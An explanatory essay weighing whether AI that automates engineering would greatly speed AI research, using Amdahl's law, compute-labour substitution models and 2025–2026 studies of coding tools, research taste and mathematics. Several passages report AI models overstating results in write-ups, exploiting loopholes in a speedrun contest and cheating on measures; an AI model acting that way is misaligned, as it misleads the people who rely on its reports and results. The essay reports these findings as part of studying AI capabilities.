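Greenblatt imagined an AI that could do most of a research engineer's job. He thought it could make the researchers at a company like OpenAI as productive as if they all worked ten times as fast, and he gave this about a 20% chance of happening by January 2027. The AI would write code, look after experiments, find bugs and reduce the compute each experiment uses, so it would not need brilliant ideas. Greenblatt first compared such AIs to junior employees who are nearly free and work around the clock at ten times human speed. He later said they would have to be about as good as a typical engineer at an AI company.

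Ruthenis expected a much smaller speedup. He thought progress depends on picking the right method and applying it to a large enough model, and that small experiments are a poor guide to what will work at large scale. New methods can also interfere with each other. One may need the network's numbers in a certain form while another keeps them in a different form to save time, and only someone who understands the whole system can reconcile the two. He also asked why such wealthy laboratories had not hired more engineers if they were short of engineering time.

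Greenblatt answered that no company can hire people who are nearly free and ten times as fast. Most people he had talked to with relevant experience thought fast execution mattered at least about as much as taste, because plenty of researchers have reasonable taste. He added that AI companies seemed to want good engineers about as much as they wanted scientists. This is only weak evidence, since he was reporting impressions. We also can't infer how much a ten-thousandth engineer would add from a company's eagerness to hire one more.

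Ruthenis then divided the labour into four layers:

1. Routine software engineering.
2. Harder work on the design of systems and the efficiency of algorithms.
3. New ideas for making AI more capable.
4. Strategic decisions, such as picking the Transformer out of many possible designs and committing a company to it.

Ruthenis argued that the fourth layer determines how fast research moves. Senior researchers need time to think and talk to each other, results from large experiments, and a supply of good ideas that nobody has tried at scale. Faster engineers help mainly with the experiments, which are limited mostly by compute. He therefore thought that automated engineering might double a company's labour productivity, but not increase it tenfold. If an AI could reliably pick out the best ideas, he would call it AGI and expect companies to stop needing human thought.

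Greenblatt and Ruthenis disagreed mainly about labour. Greenblatt accepted that a shortage of compute might hold back progress no matter how productive researchers became, though he thought this somewhat unlikely. To forecast the effect of automated engineering, we therefore have to estimate how much it adds to research labour, and then how much the extra labour speeds up progress.

### Speeding up part of the work

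Computer scientists use a rule called Amdahl's law to work out what happens when only part of a job gets faster. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 60 are engineering and 40 are decisions that only senior researchers can make. If AI does the engineering ten times as fast, the project takes 6 + 40 = 46 hours, about 2.2 times as fast. If engineering takes up 95 of the 100 hours, the project takes 9.5 + 5 = 14.5 hours, about 6.9 times as fast. Even if the engineering took no time, the two projects would be at most 2.5 and 20 times as fast.

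Ruthenis's twofold speed-up implies that engineering takes up about 56% of researchers' time, if AI does it ten times as fast. Greenblatt's tenfold speed-up would require a share of more than 90% however fast AI was, and about 93% if AI did the engineering 30 times as fast. A modest disagreement about how researchers spend their time therefore leads to very different forecasts.

Economists apply the same reasoning to whole economies. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) cites Charles Jones's estimate that unlimited automation of all mental work would raise economic output by only 50%. Mental work makes up about a third of the economy, and under Amdahl's law, speeding up one third of the work without limit multiplies total output by 1.5.

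Agrawal and colleagues model science as four main stages: choosing questions, generating ideas, designing tests and carrying them out. They assume, without showing it, that some of this work will require human judgement for perhaps another ten years, which is close to Ruthenis's position. But their equation multiplies the productivity of the four stages, so tenfold better testing makes the whole process ten times as productive. Amdahl's law gives a much smaller gain because it adds up the time each stage takes. Multiplying is reasonable if a laboratory has far more ideas worth testing than it can test, but Amdahl's law is the better guide if the laboratory would soon run out of good ideas.

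### Why the human share may change

Amdahl's law also assumes that every part of the job is necessary. Greenblatt imagined two equally promising lines of research, with researchers dividing their time evenly between them. AI makes one line 30 times as fast and is useless for the other, so Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of about 1.9. But if progress on one line can substitute for progress on the other, researchers can drop the slow line. Greenblatt thought this could still give a speed-up of more than tenfold after allowing for diminishing returns. He guessed that changes in specialisation would typically make about a twofold difference.

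Supervision has the opposite effect. The original post's author, a software engineer for 35 years though not in AI, had sometimes found it quicker to do a job than to explain it to a junior programmer. The author could not remember leading any team more than about five times as productive as the author working alone. If people have to set every task and check every result, the human share grows as the number of AI engineers rises. Greenblatt expected AIs to do much of this themselves, because they would be at least passable at deciding what to try next.

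*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which better AI could add to research labour. More efficient AI does more work on the same chips, which raises k in Amdahl's law, while more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that only people can do, which raises s. If people still have to do 40% of the work, no gain in efficiency can make the work as a whole go more than 2.5 times as fast. If each doubling of the technology also halves the human share, the limit rises to 5 times after one doubling and 10 times after two.

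An AI that can only do engineering may therefore soon reach the limit of how much it can speed up research, but AI may not be confined to engineering for long. Ruthenis's forecast of a twofold gain depends both on his account of how research works and on AI staying poor at ideas and strategy until AGI arrives.

### Compute as a second input

Researchers also need compute for their experiments. Economists often model two inputs with a formula called a constant-elasticity production function. If both inputs have equal weight, it is:

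research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the compute for experiments and L is research labour, and both equal 1 today. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one holds back the other. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes:

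research effort = 2 / (1/K + 1/L)

With compute fixed at 1, ten times as much labour gives a research effort of 2/1.1, or about 1.8. As labour grows without limit, 1/L shrinks towards zero and research effort approaches 2, so even a company with a million engineers could make progress at most twice as fast as it does today.

The table shows research effort for several values of σ, with compute unchanged. The first two amounts of labour come from the examples of Amdahl's law.

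| Elasticity (σ) | Labour × 2.2 | Labour × 6.9 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 10 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 35 | No limit |

If Ruthenis is right that labour would only about double, the elasticity hardly matters, because progress becomes about 1.4 or 1.5 times as fast in every row. It matters a great deal when AI can multiply labour a hundredfold. All these figures would be somewhat lower if researchers working in parallel duplicated each other's efforts.

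The second row uses an example value from *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* by Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might take off. He set ρ to −0.2, which makes σ about 0.83. Compute is still a bottleneck, but the limit is 32 instead of 2. Another LessWrong forecast is that fully automated engineering, combined with the taste of a median researcher at an AI company, would make algorithmic progress about five times as fast. Reaching that speed would take about 55 times today's labour at Davidson's value, while no amount would be enough at a σ of 0.5.

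Some forum members doubt that compute could be such a strict limit. They argue that with a σ of 0.5, progress would be about 25 times slower if everyone who does AI research thought 50 times more slowly, yet it would not even double if everyone thought 50 times faster. It would be a strange coincidence, in their view, if companies today employed just the amount of labour beyond which more hardly helps. But ordinary spending decisions can explain this. A company with too few people for its chips would gain by hiring, and one with too many would gain by buying chips, so sensible spending keeps the two roughly in balance.

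Improving algorithms faster also speeds up only part of AI progress. Greenblatt attributed roughly two fifths of past progress in leading language models to better algorithms, two fifths to higher spending on training and one fifth to better hardware. If algorithms improved twice as fast and the rest continued as before, overall progress would be 1.4 times as fast. If they improved ten times as fast, overall progress would be 4.6 times as fast.

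### Can labour replace experiments?

Better thinking might save compute by helping researchers design experiments more carefully, drop weak ideas earlier, or learn more from small models. Eventually, though, someone may have to test an idea at full size.

Economists can estimate how easily companies replace one input with another by looking at what they buy when prices change. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, did this for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies spent a larger share of their money on compute and a smaller share on labour. In the simplest model, this implies a σ of 2.58, which would mean that labour and compute can easily replace each other.

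In a second model, Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of experiments close to the size of the leading models. Leading models have grown so quickly that one such experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even though each arithmetic operation has become cheaper. The companies therefore devoted a growing share of their spending to experiments that were becoming relatively more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without them. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless they can also run more large experiments.

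The same data support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment. There are also only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they used a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of large experiments each company can run constant in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of their wage figures come from job advertisements and similar sources.

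Even a good estimate for those years might not apply to automated research. The companies were choosing between somewhat more people and somewhat more chips, while automation could increase labour a hundredfold with the same chips. The study gives little reason to prefer any row of the table, but it does show that the speed-up depends heavily on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

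### When could progress feed itself?

So far the calculations have treated the amount of AI labour as given. But better software also lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and they can then improve the software further. The result could be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating without additional hardware.

In the idea production function g = θ L^λ A^(−β), g is the growth rate of software efficiency, A, and L is research labour. If AIs do all the research and compute for experiments is not a bottleneck, doubling A also doubles L, so g is proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate then rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, that is, if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1.

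Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes three months. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. Ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, take about 22 months. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 11% longer, so ten doublings take about 50 months. Progress slows in the second case, but a thousandfold gain in about four years would still be enormous. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, but a forecast also needs the starting speed.

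The need for compute makes the condition stricter. Whitfill and Wu show that r above 1 is enough only when σ is above 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the inputs have equal weight, r has to be above 2. If σ is below 1, growth can keep accelerating without limit only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, and in that case a fixed number of human researchers could have caused an explosion too. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. But even when an endless explosion is impossible, as it is at Davidson's value, progress could still become many times faster before it approached the limit.

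Nobody knows r for AI software precisely. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, notes that published estimates lie on both sides of 1. He also reports that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who studied the question in 2025, criticised these estimates for assuming that software cuts the compute needed for a given ability only threefold each year. Ho thinks that using his own figure of tenfold should raise the estimates severalfold. By the definition of r, however, they would only slightly more than double for the same research input, because tenfold progress is 3.3 doublings a year and threefold is 1.6. An estimate of 0.6 would become about 1.3.

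Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how much more productive AI research becomes each time AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. In their model, progress keeps accelerating on its own if each point raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate from the speed-ups AI engineers report that productivity has risen by about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a factor of 2.4 and 15% to a factor of 4.

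Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably still too weak, but has been getting stronger. Their figure depends on how much faster engineers work, so it may be too high if, as Ruthenis argues, engineering does not determine the pace of research. They say that AI agents' lack of taste and shortages of compute and data are among the things that could weaken the feedback later.

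### Ideas that need large experiments

Ho also gives a reason to think that estimates of r are too high. They usually attribute all improvements in software to research effort. But Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the gain from the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule appeared only as companies trained larger models. With hardware fixed, AI researchers would not get that part of the gain. If half of the past doublings in efficiency came from larger training runs, the relevant r would be half as large, and the corrected estimate of 1.3 would fall back to about 0.6.

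For further evidence, Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, describes a small University of Chicago study in which Josephson's team tested several methods on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Combining three methods that help at every scale gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5. From published results, Josephson estimated that the most important scale-dependent methods gave a gain of between 10 and 50 or more, and guessed that such methods account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. Nearly all of these scale-dependent methods were the Transformer or designs derived from it.

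The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 shows that a company can do a lot with limited hardware. Its final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million on more powerful chips. But according to Josephson, the methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at large scale. A company with a tenth of its rivals' compute may still have far more than researchers used in experiments a few years earlier.

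Davidson replied to Josephson that researchers might be able to extrapolate from smaller experiments. He added that algorithmic progress had not slowed even though fewer projects could afford the largest runs. Josephson thought this was a fair point, but answered that the leading laboratories' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips.

Gundlach and colleagues' results give each side one good example. Even a small experiment would have shown the Transformer's advantage, but it would hardly have shown the benefit of the Chinchilla rule. Automated researchers with little compute could therefore find some of the most valuable ideas but miss others. Ho cites a warning from Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, that many ideas also work in small models but fail in large ones.

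Ho thinks improvements in data might depend less on large training runs, which would leave AI researchers more room to make progress. On balance, he considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before, but he still gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year.

### Taste as a substitute for compute

Research taste multiplies the effect of compute, and Whitfill and Wu's second model contains a term for it. They multiply the number of large experiments a company can run by x, the benefit of extrapolating from smaller ones. If researchers can predict the result of a full-sized run from one a thousand times smaller, x is 1,000. They keep x fixed, which assumes that AIs are no better than people at this extrapolation. If AIs have better taste, x rises, which has the same effect as buying more chips.

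The forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years, suggest how large this effect could be. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, who published it in 2025, estimated that a leading company's best researchers have about three times the research taste of its median researchers. For part of their forecast, they assumed the first AI to surpass human programmers would have taste only at the 25th percentile of the company's researchers.

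In the formula with a σ of 0.5, three times better taste counts as three times as much compute. This raises research effort from 1 to 1.5 with today's amount of labour, and from 2 to 6 with unlimited labour. Taste is therefore most valuable when labour is plentiful and compute is the bottleneck. If labour can easily replace compute, taste adds much less. With a σ of 2.58 and a hundred times as much labour, the same improvement raises research effort from about 35 to about 39.

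In a later model, released in December 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues treated the automation of coding and the improvement of taste as separate stages. AIs in this model can go on to develop better taste than any human researcher, and progress accelerates if their taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. But the threefold gap is a judgement by forecasters, and people may disagree about how far taste can rise above the best human level. A small experiment contains only limited information about a large one, however skilled the person or AI interpreting it.

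### What each view predicts

People who hold the production view have made two quite different forecasts. Greenblatt agrees with Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett that progress takes large amounts of ordinary work, but he expects automated research to speed it up greatly, while they expected a shortage of compute to limit progress fairly soon. They disagree about how far labour can replace compute, and someone can accept the production view's account of the past without answering that question.

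The table below shows how much faster methods would improve with today's compute. The numbers come from the examples above, with a σ of 0.5 where compute is hard to replace and 2.58 where it is easy to replace. The other assumptions are that engineering is 60% of the work on the insight view and 95% on the production view, that AI does it ten times as fast, and that AIs with good taste increase total labour a hundredfold. The numbers illustrate the size of the differences and are not forecasts.

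| What AI can do | Insight view | Production view, compute hard to replace | Production view, compute easy to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering only | About 1.5 times as fast, because people still choose the ideas | About 1.7 times, and never more than 2 | About 3.4 times |
| Engineering, with taste as good as the best researchers' | The main acceleration starts here, but its size depends on which ideas remain | About 6 times | About 39 times |
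| Better research than any human | A sudden jump if a few very large ideas remain | Faster only as AIs learn more from each experiment, until new chips set the pace | A software intelligence explosion if r is above 1, and otherwise a burst of progress that gradually slows |

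## Has AI so far supplied research with labour, insight or both?

By 2026 AI tools were writing most of the code at some companies, so researchers could measure how much extra engineering work the tools supplied. The best measurements come from ordinary software development, because AI laboratories publish little about how their own staff work. Researchers have also begun to test whether AI can choose good experiments, invent methods and solve open problems, and the results vary widely by task.

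### How much labour have coding tools added?

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers through 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit the use of AI tools, and by the end of the period it labelled about 90% of pull requests as the work of AI.

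Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Developers had started using AI at different times, so He et al. could compare each person's output before and after, and subtract the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. They estimated that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers, whether or not their AI use had changed. AI may have caused some of that too, for instance through automated code review, so its full effect could be anywhere between 1.5 and 2.09.

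Developers wrote about 12% more pull requests when they first adopted AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more. Spending on the company's main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that engineers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet a target. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than routine maintenance. The extra work therefore seems to have been real, although nobody measured how useful it was.

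Human reviewers could not keep up. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated review spread to 84%. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which rules out a sudden collapse in quality but would not reveal code that works now and is hard to maintain later.

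In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined whether the extra code led to more software being released and used. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and saved 180% more sets of changes. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, the finished versions that people can install. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

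Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort needed at the next stage. With that elasticity and equal weights, the formula for labour and compute would limit the gain in output to about 26%, however much code AI wrote. The estimate is for tools that leave most reviewing and releasing to people, so it could rise as AI takes over those stages. The data also exclude most software that companies write for their own use.

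The results of both studies look closer to Ruthenis's forecast of a twofold gain in labour productivity than to Greenblatt's tenfold one. However, Greenblatt was imagining AI that could do nearly all of a research engineer's job, which these tools could not. The human work that slowed progress was mostly checking and releasing code, which takes care but few rare ideas. AI researchers can often run an experiment once and throw the code away, so review may slow a laboratory less than a software company.

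### Have the laboratories sped up?

The laboratories' own reports differ. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to greater compute and organisational investment.

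In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). AI can be a major cause of progress even if that progress isn't accelerating. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory needs more research effort each year just to keep up a steady pace, and AI may have supplied that extra effort.

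In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss on unseen text, in this case its own code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws suggest that the fall should have slowed, because each further reduction takes a larger increase in compute.

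More compute alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, unless OpenAI increased it extremely fast. But the company could have found better training text, or its human researchers could have invented a new method. Training on more code would help a model predict code in particular. The timing fits the spread of capable AI agents through the laboratories, but many other things changed in the same months.

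Epoch AI ran into the same difficulty with an earlier acceleration. In its *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. It did not speed up on the fourth, which gave models only five attempts and no outside tools, so whether a laboratory's progress seems to accelerate can depend on the test. A real acceleration can also have several causes, as developers had begun to use more compute to run their models and more reinforcement learning to train them at about the same time.

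METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) explains that isolating AI's share of an improvement would require estimating how much human research and training compute contributed to it. The answer would also come late, since a gain in capability is visible only in a finished model. He et al. could partly avoid this problem because some developers in their company had not yet adopted AI. No laboratory has published a comparison of similar research teams with and without AI.

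Laboratories also publicise their successes, which makes it hard to generalise from individual examples. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that OpenAI credited one of its models with carrying out a later stage of another's training from fairly vague instructions. Anthropic has said that its model Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, and that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. On the production view, that would mean AI already does nearly everything important. On the insight view, the few per cent of decisions that people still make may be worth more than all the others, and the percentage alone can't settle which view is right.

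### Can AI choose good experiments?

In early tests of research taste, models judged work that people had proposed or finished. TastyBench, the test behind *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste*, had models rank completed papers. Anthropic built a similar test, TASTE, from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Models had to say which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers agreed with those preferences only about 77% of the time. These tests measure whether a model shares a research community's judgement, so a model with better taste than the community might score badly.

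In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured taste by its results. They wrote eight new research problems on subjects such as selecting training text, modelling human preferences and making models resist hostile instructions. The AI under test describes an experiment only in words, and a second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it on a single graphics chip and reports what happened. The first AI then decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed.

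They published one problem as an example and left it out of the test. In it, the researcher has to choose 500 million tokens, the small units into which models divide text, from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. A small model trains on the selection, and the score depends on how well that model predicts good-quality text in all nine languages. The pool has about 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, but the languages count equally. The researcher has to decide how much filtering, repetition and rebalancing will help, and each attempt uses up chip time.

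Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem. They worked under the same limits, gave their instructions to the same coding AI, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best attempt on each problem became the standard for comparison. The compute multiplier is then:

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needs to reach a score ÷ chip time the model needs to reach the same score

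If an expert took 40 hours to reach their final score and a model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model tested, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37, compared with 0.03 for GPT-4, from 2023. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5, including chip time, and $9,123 with a human expert.

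The models' final scores improved much more slowly. Relative to the experts' scores, they doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Newer models therefore reach a good answer much sooner than older ones, but the best answer they eventually find is not improving as fast. This matters for the insight view, on which progress depends more on the best idea than on how quickly someone finds a fairly good one.

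Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for inventions. They had an AI model search the literature and classify 540 of the models' final submissions by whether they used a standard recipe, combined published components, changed a published component, or contained a component not found in the literature. None contained a new component, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The human experts' submissions contained no new components either. Of these, 20% used standard recipes, 72% combined published components and 8% changed one. The problems evidently rewarded people and models for choosing and combining known methods well, so the absence of inventions is poor evidence that the models lack an ability the experts have.

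The experts were clearly better at accounting for random variation in scores. The strongest of them began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point, so it could mistake a lucky score for a real improvement.

The problems were also unusual in that a researcher could get a reliable score within minutes. For four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and said only that a score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The models had to build their own tests of progress, and the older of the two often built tests that predicted the real score badly.

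TasteVal also bears on whether AI progress could become self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues had found the feedback from faster engineering too weak on its own, and had left taste for later work. Jaffe and Sherburn added their measurements of taste to that model. In a fully automated laboratory, progress then became self-sustaining for most of the plausible values of one uncertain parameter, which describes how much progress speeds up when researchers get better. If a third of research spending still went to people, this was true only in the upper half of the range, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations. The calculation assumes that taste on one chip improves at the same rate as taste in a leading laboratory, where someone has to judge whether a method will still work in a run many thousands of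 times larger, which TasteVal does not test.

### Can AI invent a method?

Epoch AI set a harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

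This comparison is demanding, so it is weaker evidence of missing insight than it looks. Epoch AI chose a method that had already succeeded, out of everything that human researchers had been trying. When progress comes from the best of many attempts, a single researcher with the same budget would usually fall short of that best attempt too. Without results from human experts on the same task, we can't tell how far the models were behind a good individual researcher.

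Epoch AI also tested two newer models that already knew of the human method. They did better but did not fully solve the task. Knowing the decisive idea therefore helped, but some of the difficulty must have been in working out the details, as people who hold the production view would expect.

Models do come up with new ideas when they have a clear target and quick feedback. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a LessWrong post, three models tried to cut the time needed to train a small network to recognise images with 94% accuracy. Claude Fable 5 introduced new ideas and set the best time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made shallow changes. Fable 5 also exploited loopholes in the rules. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a similar but much larger contest, in which 18 models made 153 runs, some lasting eight days. The company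 is not convinced that methods from such contests would work when training a real model, so even a winning new idea may have little value elsewhere.

### When nobody provides a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the score. They obtained the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an AI agent, and asked the papers' authors to grade what it wrote. The questions were how to control the personas that language models adopt, and how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it was built for. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and extra money for chips.

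The agents handled all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nearly every collaborator who made a forecast had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. But the graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to those the graders had started with, so a shortage of initial ideas was not the main problem. The agents then abandoned these hypotheses after small, weak tests. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, often for the same faults that the human graders later found, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. Neither started again with a different approach, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

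This is a failure of research taste in a broad sense, which includes knowing how much evidence is enough to drop an idea and when a whole project needs a new direction. It doesn't fit the usual picture of a missing flash of genius, and it doesn't seem to be a shortage of labour, since the agents had plenty of time and money left.

Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team disclosed this and released most of its records. When they repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the failures recurred.

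A particular model's weaknesses can't fully explain these differences between tests. Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote both rejected papers, was nearly as efficient as the best experts in TasteVal, with a multiplier of 0.84. It chose the next experiment well when someone else had defined the problem and the score, but badly when it also had to decide what would count as an answer.

| What the AI had to do | How it could tell whether it was succeeding | Result |
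|---|---|---|
| Choose experiments for a set problem | A reliable score within minutes | The best model was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts |
| Invent a training method as good as a recent human one | The results of its own experiments | Two models achieved 15% and 2% of the human gain |
| Answer an open research question | Its own judgement and critical reviews | Graders rejected both papers |

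Anthropic researchers made a similar distinction after using AI agents to study how a weaker model can help train a stronger one. They concluded that automated research is already practical when a computer can grade the outcome, and that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing good measures. Their agents also found unexpected ways to cheat on the measures.

How much this limits AI development depends on how much of that development a laboratory can turn into problems with a score. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about Kirgis and colleagues' study, leaves open whether faster progress requires such research. A company could perhaps make a lot of progress by lowering loss and raising test scores. But if it needs a new paradigm, someone may first have to notice that improving the current scores is taking it in the wrong direction.

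Results from agents that can do only part of the research may also be a poor guide to how later systems will perform. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a LessWrong post, argues that such agents will meet diminishing returns even if a later system that could do all of the research would not. A 2026 experiment in which agents ran out of useful things to try would therefore be weak evidence about that later system.

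### Labour and insight in mathematics

AI's results in mathematics have been far more dramatic, and two from the autumn of 2026 are very different from each other. The first concerns finite simple groups, which are to finite groups of symmetries roughly what prime numbers are to whole numbers. Mathematicians had already classified all of them in a proof of about 15,000 pages, spread over many papers. The company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that it had converted this proof into a form that a computer can check line by line. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, finished the work in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

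This was labour on an enormous scale. Human mathematicians had already established what was true and supplied the main ideas, and the agents could use the proof checker to test each step. The agents had to fill many gaps, which must have taken some ingenuity. But the work could be divided into thousands of parts, and adding more agents helped.

The second result is only five pages long and concerns the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem is about operators, which transform vectors much as a matrix does. In a finite-dimensional space with complex numbers and at least two dimensions, every matrix maps at least one line into itself. Mathematicians wanted to know whether, similarly, every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some closed subspace other than zero and the whole space into itself.

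On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a paper, signed by Claude, that proves the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no by constructing an operator with no non-trivial invariant subspace. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

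A decisive construction that specialists had missed for decades is close to what most people mean by an insight. But the length of the proof is weak evidence of how the model found it, because a short proof can come from a long search in which the model discards nearly every construction it tries. Human mathematicians discard most of their attempts too, so a large search would not make the result less of an idea.

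Yudkowsky's definition offers a clearer test, because he reserves "insight" for knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier. A counterexample settles one question, and it is too early to know whether mathematicians or other AI models can use the same construction to settle many more. If they can, it will be an insight in his sense as well.

There have been many examples, not just one that could have been lucky. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong member djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of AI results. This is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four.

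Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. AI's results were therefore not mostly the kind that a program can find by testing one candidate after another. People had also worked on many of the problems for a long time, so it is unlikely that all they needed was a little more routine work. In at least some cases, AI must have found an idea that a large and able community had missed.

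However, the count covers only problems that people had already stated, so it leaves out asking new questions and building theories that give mathematicians something new to study. Ranking problems by mentions also favours famous ones, which AI companies have a particular reason to try to solve. The 32 results are strong evidence that AI can supply ideas as well as labour once someone has posed a precise question, but much weaker evidence about whether it can choose the questions.

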